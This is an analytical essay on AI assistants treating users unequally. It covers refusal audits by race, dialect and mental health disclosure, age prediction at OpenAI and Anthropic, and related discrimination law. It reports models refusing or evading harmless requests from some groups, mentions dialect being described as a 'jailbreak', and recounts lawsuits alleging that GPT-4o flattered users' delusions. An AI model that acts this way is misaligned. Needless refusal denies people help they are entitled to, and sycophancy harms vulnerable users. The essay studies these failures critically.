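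The other two models did not share this pattern. GPT-4 refused the same users 0.03% of the time, less than its rate without a biography, and Llama 3 showed almost no difference. But all three gave less accurate answers to less educated users on the questions about misconceptions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that a language model wrote many of the biographies and may have produced caricatures.

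### Stating an identity and sounding like one

Few users tell an assistant their race, but many write in a dialect. Haq and Saldías compared stated race with dialect in April 2026, using Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models had to respond in one sentence to about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion".

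In the stated version, the user wrote "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same with "White" or "Singaporean". In the dialect version, the user stated nothing, but the instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" or "Eh, I need help with this leh". The sentence opening itself stayed in standard English. Qwen refused nothing, so all the refusals come from Gemma:

| How the user came across | Failures to answer (of 2,201) | Rate | Open refusals among them |
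|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stated: Black | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |
| Stated: White | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
| Stated: Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |
| African American English | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| Standard English, nothing stated | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
| Singaporean English | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |

Most of the increase appeared whichever profile the user stated. When he called himself White, the rate rose from 4.5% to 20.7%. Every profile in the test mentioned race, so the test can't show whether Gemma was reacting to that or to the extra sentence. Yildirim found that a biography with no mention of race also raised refusals in several models. The cleanest comparison is between the Black and White profiles, which differ by one word and had a difference of 182 failures.

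Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The figures for Singaporean English fit that description, but those for African American English fit it only in comparison with the stated profiles, because its refusal rate was slightly higher than that for standard English with no profile stated. The near-zero refusal rate they report for both dialects comes from a statistical model that adjusts for each prompt's difficulty.

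Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were open refusals. The other 97.8% were evasions, mostly requests for the "full prompt". An auditor who searched only for phrases like "I cannot" would have missed nearly all the failures and concluded that the White profile fared worst.

Gemma's requests for the full prompt count as a restriction, even though the prompts really were fragments. For 706 of them, Gemma answered some users and put off others, who did not get the usual quality of answer. The restriction is mild, since another message might fix it, but it is harder to notice than a refusal. Someone who reads "please provide the full prompt" will probably blame their own wording and has no obvious reason to complain. GPT-3.5 did something similar with age. It gave invented users aged 13 to 17 the fewest stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry", and gently changed the subject instead.

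### Disclosed conditions and newer models

Yildirim's experiment from March 2026 used the most recent commercial models of any test here, though all of them now have successors. Claude Opus 4.5 refused more harmless tasks after the user mentioned a mental health condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern, refusing 19.3% of harmless tasks with no user biography, 27.8% with a biography, and 32.4% with both a biography and the mental health disclosure. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek 3.2 refused about 1% or less in all three cases.

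Yildirim also tested whether other health disclosures had the same effect, substituting "a physical disability" or "a chronic health condition" in tests of three models. Neither reliably changed how well the models completed harmless tasks. The mental health sentence lowered completion scores by 5.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.6 points for DeepSeek 3.2, and both drops were statistically significant. Almost identical drops in the main analysis were not significant, because the correction for multiple comparisons there covered eight models instead of three. The evidence for a reaction specific to mental illness is therefore suggestive at best. The follow-up also left out Opus, the model with the largest rise in refusals.

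A model can also treat users differently without refusing or evading a question. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six models to everyday dilemmas, such as whether a tired employee should join colleagues for drinks. They first checked that the advice changed when the user claimed a trait stereotypically associated with autism or its opposite, for example poor or good social skills. Then they replaced the trait with a statement that the user was autistic. Most of the models became more likely to advise the user to skip social events, avoid confrontation, stay with the familiar and not pursue romance.

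This design reveals more about the reason for a difference than a count of refusals can, because it shows that the models treat "autistic" much like a claim to be introverted or uninterested in romance. Whether the advice is worse is a separate question. Some of the eleven autistic people whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed found it affirming, and others found it infantilising. A tired person may welcome being told it is fine to go home, but not if every assistant says so every week.

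Evidence on stated age is thinner. Only Li and colleagues varied it, on a model that is now very old.

### Who asks and whom the request is about

Some audits measure whether refusals depend on the group a request targets, rather than on who the user is. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted 41 different groups into 800 harmful requests, such as a request for an essay arguing that a group does not deserve good jobs, and gave the user no identity. On average across Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the models refused most often when the target was Mexican, Jewish, Muslim or transgender, and least often when it was American, Canadian, French or Taoist. GPT-4o was an exception on gender, where its differences were not significant.

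When a test asks models to write abuse about a group, refusal protects that group. Canadians and Taoists have grounds to complain in this case, because the models are more willing to write abuse about them. But when a user who belongs to the group makes a harmless request, a refusal hurts the person it was presumably meant to protect.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, show how refusing prompts about a group can turn into refusing members of that group. They audited 21 publicly downloadable models, using both harmless and harmful prompts about various groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.61% overall. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused a message whose writer said they were proud to be Jewish, on the ground that a reply might seem discriminatory.

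Models that refused more harmless prompts were generally no safer. Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones (−0.03). Airavata, a model built for Hindi, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts on one benchmark and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. It also had the worst result for any single group, producing harmful content for 8.99% of the hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities. An operator that defends uneven refusals as necessary for safety would need evidence that they make its own model safer.

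### How a model learns to do this

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Information about the writer improves these predictions, because a Dallas Cowboys supporter and a retired nurse tend to write about different things in different ways. The model can therefore come to track a writer's likely politics, age or health without anyone asking it to. GPT-3.5 made surprisingly fine distinctions of this kind. In Li and colleagues' test, it treated the Cuban-American user as by far the most conservative of the Latino users. Cuban-Americans do lean Republican, while most other Hispanic Americans lean Democratic.

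*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of disabled people who use AI assistants, quotes a participant who makes media about blindness and edits transcripts with ChatGPT. The participant could not remember ever disclosing a disability to it and said, "I think it picked up on it from all my content." If an assistant stores such a guess in its memory, the guess could affect later requests that have nothing to do with blindness.

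Inferring a trait doesn't by itself cause refusals. Those come mostly from later training, in which developers show the model examples of requests to refuse, and people or other models rate its answers. Suppose that 80% of the training examples naming group A are hateful, because people on the internet often attack that group, and 20% of those naming group B are. A new message arrives whose wording is three times as common in harmless messages as in hateful ones. A model that weighed the evidence correctly, given those examples, would put the chance that the message is hateful at

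- group A: (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) = 57%
- group B: (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3) = 8%

If the model refuses anything above 50%, it refuses the message about A and answers the same message about B. This is a form of statistical discrimination, even though nobody chose the result. The insurer's usual defence is that a mortality table describes the people who buy the policies. That defence is not available here, because the model's percentages describe whatever examples the developers collected and may have no bearing on the people who use the assistant.

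Researchers have proposed other causes of unequal refusals. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that models learn from human ratings to avoid misinforming people, and so withhold answers from users who seem unlikely to understand them. Haq and Saldías think safety training makes models respond to identity words but not to dialect. They cite findings that African American English makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and that the automated scorers used in training often give it lower scores. Yildirim offers three explanations for the mental health result: the model may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability, a separate filter may react to the keyword, or the extra sentence may distract the model from the task.

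All of these are conjectures, including the arithmetic above. The tests show that changing only an identity word can change how often a particular model refuses. They show much less about why, since the researchers studied the models from outside. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal patterns stay fairly stable within a family of models, and take this as a sign that training after the prediction stage matters most. With so few generations to compare, however, the difference between families was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A developer could learn more about the cause by retraining a model on examples balanced between groups and repeating the audit.

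### From invented users to real ones

Automated grading is probably the smallest problem with these studies. Two reviewers who checked 504 responses in the dialect study found no false alarms and only two or three missed refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas used two models as judges, whose ratings agreed well on needless refusals but much less well on what counted as harmful.

The use of invented users is a bigger concern, because real people rarely start a chat with a paragraph about themselves, and some deliberately leave things out. A hard-of-hearing participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* saw no reason to mention hearing loss in a text chat. Several of the tests also used downloadable models without the filters, stored memories and standing instructions that commercial assistants have, any of which could widen or close a gap in refusal rates between users.

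No study here measured what users lost when a model refused them. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports what people said about refusals they had met when seeking mental health support from language models. Many found the standard referrals to outside help dismissive or out of reach, while the mental health professionals in the study mostly approved of referring people to human care. These accounts are useful evidence of how a refusal feels, but they can't show whether the models refused these people more than others.

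The audits are therefore good evidence that a given model can treat users differently, but they don't reliably measure how often this harms a given company's customers. The company could find that out from its own logs.

### How the law would class an unplanned disparity

In Britain, these disparities would often be direct rather than indirect discrimination, even though nobody plans them. British courts don't ask about motive in a direct discrimination case, as the case of the men who paid to swim at Eastleigh showed. If an assistant fails a user more often because a sentence contains "Black" instead of "White", it looks like direct race discrimination, which the operator cannot justify by pointing to a legitimate aim. The operator would have a weak defence in saying that the trigger was a word and not a race, since "African-American" could have passed, because almost all the people who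 lose out by calling themselves Black are Black. A user whose dialect is mishandled would still have to argue indirect discrimination.

A claim about an unintended disparity is harder to make under American law, because California's Unruh Act generally requires intent and the federal statutes that allow claims without it mostly don't cover consumer services. Those statutes could apply, though, if an employer or landlord used the same model with applicants.

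Even where the law is favourable, a single user would struggle to prove that identity made the difference. Gemma failed the Black profile on 637 prompts and the White profile on 455. At least 182 of the 637 failures would therefore not have happened to the White profile, which is

182 / 637 = 29%.

On these totals alone, a Black user who failed to get an answer could not show that race was more likely than not the reason. But 29 per cent is only a minimum, because the two profiles may have failed on different prompts. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would give the true figure. An operator could test a real complaint by rerunning the request many times with the trait removed. The user can try this too, but without access to the assistant's memory and hidden instructions, they may not be running the same test.

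## Assistants that estimate a user's age

The uneven refusals that researchers found in Gemma and Claude seem unplanned, whereas OpenAI openly estimates whether ChatGPT's users are under 18. It moves those it takes for minors to a restricted version and tells them when it does. An adult it mistakes for a teenager therefore knows what happened and can usually undo it. That makes age prediction easier to defend than a pattern of refusals nobody can see, though it still misjudges many users' ages.

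### How ChatGPT decides who is a teenager

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him write the first draft of his suicide note. The next month, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI wrote that when its principles conflict it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, the company admitted that this was "a privacy compromise for adults" but considered it worthwhile.

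Age prediction reached ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists a user's stated age as just one signal, alongside patterns of use over time, so a prediction can override a stated birth date. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, or has too little information, it defaults to the safer version, even if the user is an adult. This presumably disadvantages people with new accounts most. Predictions also change, so an adult can use the ordinary version for months before the software moves them to the safer one.

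Since August 2026 the restricted version has been ChatGPT for Teens, meant for people aged 13 to 17. It restricts roleplay and reduces gore, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes dangerous viral challenges or extreme dieting. Under OpenAI's rules in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the assistant should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings, and it steers users who seem to be shortcutting an assignment towards a mode that asks guiding questions. Many adults would barely notice some of these restrictions, but a novelist might mind more, since under OpenAI's 2025 plan the assistant would not discuss suicide with teenagers even for creative writing.

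If the software moves an adult to the teen version, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Passing the check ends age prediction for that account. An adult who fails may stay in the teen version, and Persona allows only a limited number of failed attempts, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* Where the law requires verification, as in Italy, a user who misses the deadline can lose all access to the account until they verify their age.

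### Services that turn minors away

Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18, so an adult mistaken for a minor loses access to the whole service. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts. SQ Magazine reported that these users can then prove their age through Yoti, an age-checking company whose methods include estimating age from a selfie. *Identity verification on Claude* also describes an appeal form.

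On phones in certain US states, Claude relies on the age that Apple's or Google's app store reports. Anthropic cannot change that age if it is wrong, so *Minimum age requirement access restriction* directs the user to Apple or Google. An adult whose parent set up the account as part of a family group may need the parent's help to correct the age.

In *Help with age verification*, posted on a forum for blind and low-vision users, Seamus (2026) reports that Anthropic paused his or her account in May after judging that it belonged to a child, which cut off access to the chats and memory stored in it. The face check never recognised Seamus, who had no ID yet, and the verification link was due to expire after 28 days. Seamus regained access only in November, after getting a state ID, photographing it with a new phone, and scanning a code displayed on a school laptop. Yoti's app let Seamus read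 three words aloud to prove that a live person was present, but it still couldn't estimate an age. This is one person's account, and most adults with good sight and a passport would probably have finished in minutes.

Google and Character.AI also estimate ages. In July 2025, Google's YouTube announced that it would use a method similar to OpenAI's to block teenagers from some content. Google also offers its Gemini assistant to teenagers with added protections. In November 2025, Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with them. Both companies later settled several lawsuits over minors' use of chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

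### Missed minors and restricted adults

OpenAI's software also mistakes minors for adults. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a March 2026 article in The Decoder summarising a Wall Street Journal report, reported that the software misclassified about 12% of minors "at times" and that about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. The error mattered more because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic text chats, which it postponed indefinitely that month, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems.

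OpenAI has given no matching figure for adults. Its help page concedes only that age prediction "is not perfect", and TechRadar reported complaints without a rate. The effect of different rates is easy to work out, though. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, roughly what OpenAI reported in late 2025, of whom 100 million are minors. The software misses 12 million minors and correctly flags 88 million. For the 700 million adults, the result depends on the assumed false-positive rate:

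| Adults wrongly flagged | Adults restricted | Adults' share of all flagged accounts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 7 million | 7% |
| 2% | 14 million | 14% |
| 5% | 35 million | 28% |

The software's error rate is six times as high for minors as for adults, but there are seven adults for every minor. At 2%, it therefore wrongly restricts more adults than it misses minors.

On a service that few minors use, a larger share of the same software's flags would be wrong. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, notes that relatively few teenagers report using Claude directly. Suppose a hypothetical service has 10 million users, 1% of them minors, and the software still misses 12% of minors and wrongly flags 2% of adults. It would flag 88,000 minors and 198,000 adults, so 69% of the people flagged would be adults. If the operator also closes their accounts, it imposes the heavier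 penalty where the evidence against each person is weaker. Anthropic may well have better software or demand more evidence before it acts, but a low error rate per user would not by itself show that most of its flags are right.

Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT suggest that the 12% figure may understate the share of minors the software misses early on. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that testers with adult accounts spent a week sending roughly 1,000 prompts about topics such as puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even after they repeatedly wrote that they were 13. A week on a test account gives little data to software that relies on patterns over time, and adults acting as children may not behave like them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of defaulting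 to the safer version when unsure.

Behaviour can also mislead the software. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* points out that a child on a family computer may inherit an adult's profile, and that young people quickly learn to imitate adult language. Presumably, an adult could also inherit a child's profile.

Estimating age from a face instead of behaviour also produces errors. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from photographs. Error rates were almost always higher for women's faces than for men's, and accuracy also varied with where people were born. Suppose half of the 14 million wrongly flagged adults are women, and a selfie check meant to correct those mistakes fails 4% of women and 2% of men. Twice as many women as men would then need to show ID, 280,000 compared with 140,000.

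### Laws that require age checks

In 2025, researchers from a watchdog group posed as 13-year-olds and found that ChatGPT usually warned them about risky behaviour but then gave detailed plans for drug use, very low-calorie diets or self-injury, according to Ortutay (2026) in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*. Legislators have responded to such harms by requiring operators to treat minors differently and, increasingly, to find out which users are minors.

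California's first chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which can include a general-purpose assistant if it gives human-like answers and is capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across conversations. When an operator knew that a user was a minor, SB 243 required it to disclose that the chatbot was AI, remind the user to take a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. An operator that didn't know a user's age had none of these duties, and therefore had little reason to ask.

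Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, removes that advantage. An operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators will get ages mainly from a signal sent by the user's phone or computer. As Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, another Californian statute requires operating systems to collect a user's age when an account is set up and pass it to apps as one of four brackets. If there is no signal, as when someone uses a chatbot in a browser, the operator must follow the standard in California's social media law. That law's proposed rules permit facial analysis, government ID and cryptographic proof of age, but not a user's own declaration. Eichen and Leong's summary doesn't mention predicting age from behaviour, so OpenAI may need to add another method for people who use ChatGPT in a browser.

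From July 2027, children's accounts must start with memory of past conversations and push notifications turned off, and with use limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that chooses to protect everyone instead of checking ages must keep the same limits for each user until it actually knows that the user is an adult. This option avoids sorting users by age, but on the earlier figures it would restrict 700 million adults to avoid wrongly restricting 14 million. Few operators of general-purpose assistants are likely to choose it.

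The law gives operators more reason to avoid mistaking minors for adults than to avoid mistaking adults for minors. A child harmed by a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf, and public prosecutors can also enforce the law. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version would have to rely on some other law. A cautious company will therefore lower the score at which it treats someone as a minor.

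Under Adam's Law, an operator may also exclude minors. It then avoids the risk assessments, audits and parental controls, and only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Newsom had wanted to prevent exclusion. When he vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, he wrote that the state cannot prepare young people for AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether" (quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*). Adam's Law doesn't directly prevent minors from using AI, but it makes Anthropic's policy of excluding them cheaper to follow than OpenAI's policy of admitting them.

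New York passed its own law on October 28, 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans 12 categories of chatbot behaviour with minors, including flattery, claims to be human and outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier version, arguing that rules this broad would effectively shut minors out of useful tools, including educational ones. This is plausible because a company may find it simpler to exclude teenagers than to ensure that its assistant never flatters them. New York is more careful about age checks, though, than California appears to be. Operators must offer several methods, at least one of which does not depend on government ID, and delete the age data afterwards. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports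 penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

Colorado also passed a law in 2026 that requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, not only companions.

### Limits on refusing people by age

A state's power to demand these checks has constitutional limits. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that minors have free-speech rights. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages, and treated the burden on adults as incidental. A state can therefore probably require an age check before sexual roleplay, but an order that an assistant keep teenagers away from violent fiction would be harder to defend. Neither case restricts what OpenAI does voluntarily.

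California's Unruh Act restricts private companies, and courts have applied it to age, as in *Candelore v. Tinder*. Adam's Law should help operators defend themselves under the Act because they can now cite a statute that requires special treatment of minors, as could the bars that *Marina Point* allowed to exclude children. A company that excludes minors entirely can also cite the provision in Adam's Law for operators that prohibit child users. This provision suggests that legislators expected some operators to exclude minors, although that does not quite amount to authorising them to.

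Britain's Equality Act would let OpenAI defend its treatment of the misclassified adult as proportionate. A court would presumably count the errors and also ask whether the teen version protects teenagers. The evidence on that is mixed. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay with teenagers. But when clinicians thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, it named a hotline in 33% of answers before ChatGPT for Teens launched and in 23% afterwards. Fowler doesn't say how many prompts those percentages are based on, and OpenAI could reply that the assistant more often told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

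The Act also has an exception for providers that ask young-looking customers for proof of age before selling something the law restricts by age, such as alcohol. British shops commonly ask anyone who looks under 25, although the drinking age is 18, so most people they ask may be old enough. The law tolerates this high rate of false positives, presumably because a 23-year-old who is asked can show a card and complete the purchase.

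The exception fits an assistant only loosely, since no law sets a minimum age for most of what people ask it. Explicit content fits better, because Britain's Online Safety Act has required effective age checks for online pornography since July 2025. For everything else, the operator would need the general defence of proportionality. It could still argue that a quick selfie resembles showing a card to a cashier. That comparison is weaker if a company stores a record of the check, even for seven days, and it fails for someone like Seamus. In Britain, the duty to make reasonable adjustments would probably require the operator to offer an age check that blind users can complete.

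### Everyone is young once

Many people accept an assistant that restricts users by age but would reject one that restricted them by race. The usual reason, which Frees and Huang gave for age-based insurance prices, is that everyone passes through each age. Daniels developed this idea in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988). A society that treats people differently by race leaves some worse off than others over their whole lives, but one that consistently treats the young differently from the old gives each person both kinds of treatment in turn. For example, a rule that withholds violent roleplay from the age of 13 until 18 applies to everyone for the same five years.

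The argument works fairly well for teenagers. It assumes that each generation faces the same rule, which is not yet true of assistants, because people who turned 18 before 2026 never faced age prediction as minors. But the restriction also protects today's teenagers, at the age when they are most likely to need it. OpenAI justifies the age line by citing known differences between teenagers and adults in impulse control, risk perception and susceptibility to peers. These differences are averages, and some 16-year-olds are more sensible than some 30-year-olds. An assistant could test each user's maturity instead, but the test would be intrusive and probably less accurate than going by date of birth.

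Errors that classify adults as teenagers don't even out over a lifetime. An adult who writes simply, works at night or attends a residential college may be misclassified year after year, while most adults never have to prove their age. The misclassified adults get no matching gain at another age. Daniels's argument can therefore justify a rule that gives teenagers less, but it doesn't justify applying that rule to adults by mistake. Justifying those mistakes requires a separate argument that they are worth accepting.

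Equal treatment over a lifetime does not help someone who needs information now. A 15-year-old who is being abused, thinks she may be pregnant, or wonders whether he is gay cannot wait until 18 for an answer. Adam's Law addresses part of this problem by expressly allowing age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances. If an operator believes a child is about to attempt suicide, it may offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead of telling a parent, and it need not tell a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child.

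The time limits are harder to defend for teenagers whose parents are absent or hostile. If no parent links an account, nobody can raise the two-hour daily limit, so a 17-year-old who looks after herself can't get the extra study time available to one with attentive parents. OpenAI's policy chief, Ann O'Leary, told the Associated Press that the company wants to avoid "talking down" to teenagers, but a limit that only a parent can raise seems condescending to teenagers who look after themselves.

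### How much a quick correction justifies

An operator that wants to minimise harm should restrict an account if leaving it alone would do more expected harm than restricting it. Let *p* be the probability that the user is a minor, *H* the harm of missing a minor, and *C* the harm of restricting an adult. The operator should then restrict when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

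Suppose treating a minor as an adult is nine times as bad as restricting an adult. The operator should then restrict anyone whose chance of being a minor is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, even though nine in ten people just above that threshold are adults. If a selfie lets adults leave the teen version quickly and cuts their average loss to a third, the threshold falls to 3.6%. If the operator instead closes the whole account, tripling an adult's original loss, the threshold rises to 25%.

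These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores what teenagers lose when the operator correctly restricts them. Subtracting that loss from *H* would raise every threshold, particularly for topics such as sexual health. Even so, fairly weak evidence can justify a mild restriction that is quick to undo, which supports OpenAI's practice of moving people to the teen version when it is unsure of their age. The same evidence would not justify deactivating a Claude account and leaving the user to recover it.

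For some adults, having to send a selfie to prove their age is itself a loss of privacy. One user quoted by TechRadar would rather cancel a subscription than send one. People can reasonably distrust Persona's promise to delete their photograph, and an adult who stays in the teen version to avoid the check is still worse off. OpenAI could reduce this harm by accepting a phone's age signal where one exists, since the signal reveals only the user's age bracket.

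The average also hides which adults are harmed most. When most adults can correct a mistake quickly, the threshold for flagging users falls, so the software flags more people, including those who cannot correct the mistake. If 5% of the 14 million restricted adults have no usable ID and a face that the software misjudges, 700,000 people remain restricted. A faster selfie check for everyone else would not help them, and could add to their number if the operator then lowered the threshold further. They need another way to prove their age, such as review by a person. New York's requirement of a method without government ID will help some of them, but it would not have helped Seamus if the only alternative was the face check that had already failed.

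## Restricting or protecting users who reveal an illness

ChatGPT has to estimate a user's age, but users often tell it about their illnesses. Michael Lines, a competitive powerlifter in California, told it that he had bipolar disorder and which medication he took. In early 2025 he became manic, came to believe that he was Jesus Christ, and spent weeks discussing this with GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. At the end of March he took an overdose and nearly died. He sued OpenAI on July 1, 2026.

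*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), by Tech Justice Law, one of the two legal groups representing Lines, quotes the chats at length. When Lines wrote that he was "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion", GPT-4o replied that he might have a divine calling and that "doubt is part of the journey". Later it wrote as though it were Jesus. It allegedly gave him no crisis line when he asked for help, and encouraged him on the day of the overdose.

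No court has tested these allegations, and some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the transcripts. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission seems to concern an update OpenAI released after the overdose. *California Man With Bipolar Disorder Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions*, a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, dates the update to April 2025.

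Lines is suing for product liability, negligence and unfair competition, not discrimination, although his complaint uses the language of discrimination law when it alleges that OpenAI denied him "full and equal" service because of his disability. A discrimination claim would have been awkward because OpenAI gave Lines the same model as everyone else, and his grievance is that the model was more dangerous for him and OpenAI did nothing about it. Courts also disagree about whether the ADA covers online services.

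An operator that wanted to avoid another case like Lines's might restrict everyone who mentions bipolar disorder, but a stable user who wanted help with a spreadsheet could then sue for discrimination. Lines's lawyers do not ask for such a rule. In Tech Justice Law's *OpenAI Ignored Internal Research*, they argue that the missing "baseline protections" would have protected all consumers. This is plausible, since a model should not tell any user that he is Jesus. The conflict between protecting users and treating them equally remains, though, because they also argue in the complaint that OpenAI should have flagged a user with a stated history of bipolar disorder who made grandiose claims for weeks.

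### Which safety rules the ADA allows

The main federal rules for businesses open to the public are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific Requirements*. A business may not use eligibility criteria that screen out or tend to screen out disabled people unless it can show that the criteria are necessary for providing the service. It may impose safety requirements, but they must be based on "actual risks", not on speculation, stereotypes or generalisations about disabled people. It must also make reasonable changes to its policies when a disabled customer needs them, unless a change would fundamentally alter the service.

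A minimum height for some amusement park rides and a swimming requirement for a rafting trip could both be lawful safety requirements, according to government guidance reproduced by Corada. Each protects customers by testing for something that affects the danger to them. A rafting company that replaced its swimming test with a ban on everyone with a psychiatric diagnosis would be relying on a generalisation about them.

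A separate rule lets a business exclude a person who poses a "direct threat". *Public Accommodations*, from the disability research centre ILRU, defines this as a significant risk to the health or safety of *others* that no change of policy or extra help would eliminate. The business must assess the individual, using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. It must consider how severe the risk is, how long it will last, how likely injury is, and whether a reasonable change would reduce it. ILRU pairs the rule with *Matheis v. CSL Plasma* (2019), in which a federal appeals court required evidence of actual risk from a donation centre that refused anyone who used a service animal to manage anxiety.

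The direct-threat rule would not have allowed OpenAI to exclude Lines, because he endangered himself. It better fits the lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. If that is true, his conduct gave an operator grounds to stop him, whether or not he had ever mentioned a diagnosis.

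### When an employer may protect a worker from himself

Employers have a defence that shops and other public businesses lack. Mario Echazabal began working for contractors at a Chevron oil refinery in 1972. Chevron twice offered him a job and twice withdrew the offer after a medical examination showed liver damage, which doctors eventually traced to hepatitis C. Chevron's doctors said chemicals at the refinery would worsen his condition. Chevron then asked the contractor employing him to move him away from the chemicals or remove him from the refinery, and the contractor laid him off.

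The ADA lets employers reject workers who would endanger others but does not mention workers who would endanger themselves. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission added danger to oneself by regulation, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that addition in *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Echazabal* (2002). Under the statute, job standards "may include" a rule about danger to others, and Justice David Souter, writing for the Court, read this as only an example. He also thought that an employer would be "asking for trouble" under workplace safety law if it hired someone whom the job would endanger. Chevron's problem resembled OpenAI's in that one law restricted its freedom to exclude a person and another required it to keep him safe.

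The National Council on Disability's *Chevron v. Mario Echazabal Amicus Brief* (2002) had argued that Congress regarded such exclusions as impermissible paternalism. Souter agreed that Congress was worried about paternalism, but thought its target was employers who excluded whole classes of disabled people because of "untested and pretextual stereotypes". The regulation avoided this by requiring employers to assess the particular worker. Souter cited a Senate report that objected to fears "based on averages and group-based predictions". The Court therefore did not let employers use statistical discrimination to protect people from themselves, even in the case that gives employers the most room to offer such protection. Two medical witnesses had disputed the findings of Chevron's doctors, and the Court left a lower court to decide whether the company's assessment was good enough.

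The philosopher Norman Daniels found the case difficult. In *Chevron v Echazabal* (2003), he observes that a strong objection to paternalism may be incompatible with the reasons for protecting workers at all, because safety rules already limit the risks any worker may accept. He thinks the answer depends partly on whether individual medical assessments avoid stereotyping.

Daniels's point is less helpful to an assistant's operator. One reason to limit the risks workers may accept is that they need the wage and may agree to almost anything to get it. A user who wants help with a spreadsheet is under no similar pressure, and the task does not endanger their health.

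### Universities that sent students away

Universities faced the same conflict two decades before AI companies did. Jordan Nott, a student at George Washington University, became depressed after a close friend's suicide and checked himself into the university hospital in October 2004. The Bazelon Center, the mental health law group that represented him, reports in *Nott v. George Washington University* that within hours the university sent him a letter barring him from his dormitory until counsellors cleared him. A second letter the next day charged him with "endangering behavior". Facing possible expulsion, he withdrew and finished his degree elsewhere.

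Campus Safety Magazine's *Former Student, George Washington U. Settle Lawsuit* traces policies of sending suicidal students home to two earlier court rulings about schools. Administrators who feared liability for a suicide had a reason to send the student home, where a death would be harder to blame on them, but it is much less clear that the student was safer there. A Bazelon Center lawyer told Psychiatric News that she had heard of evicted students living in cars and homeless shelters.

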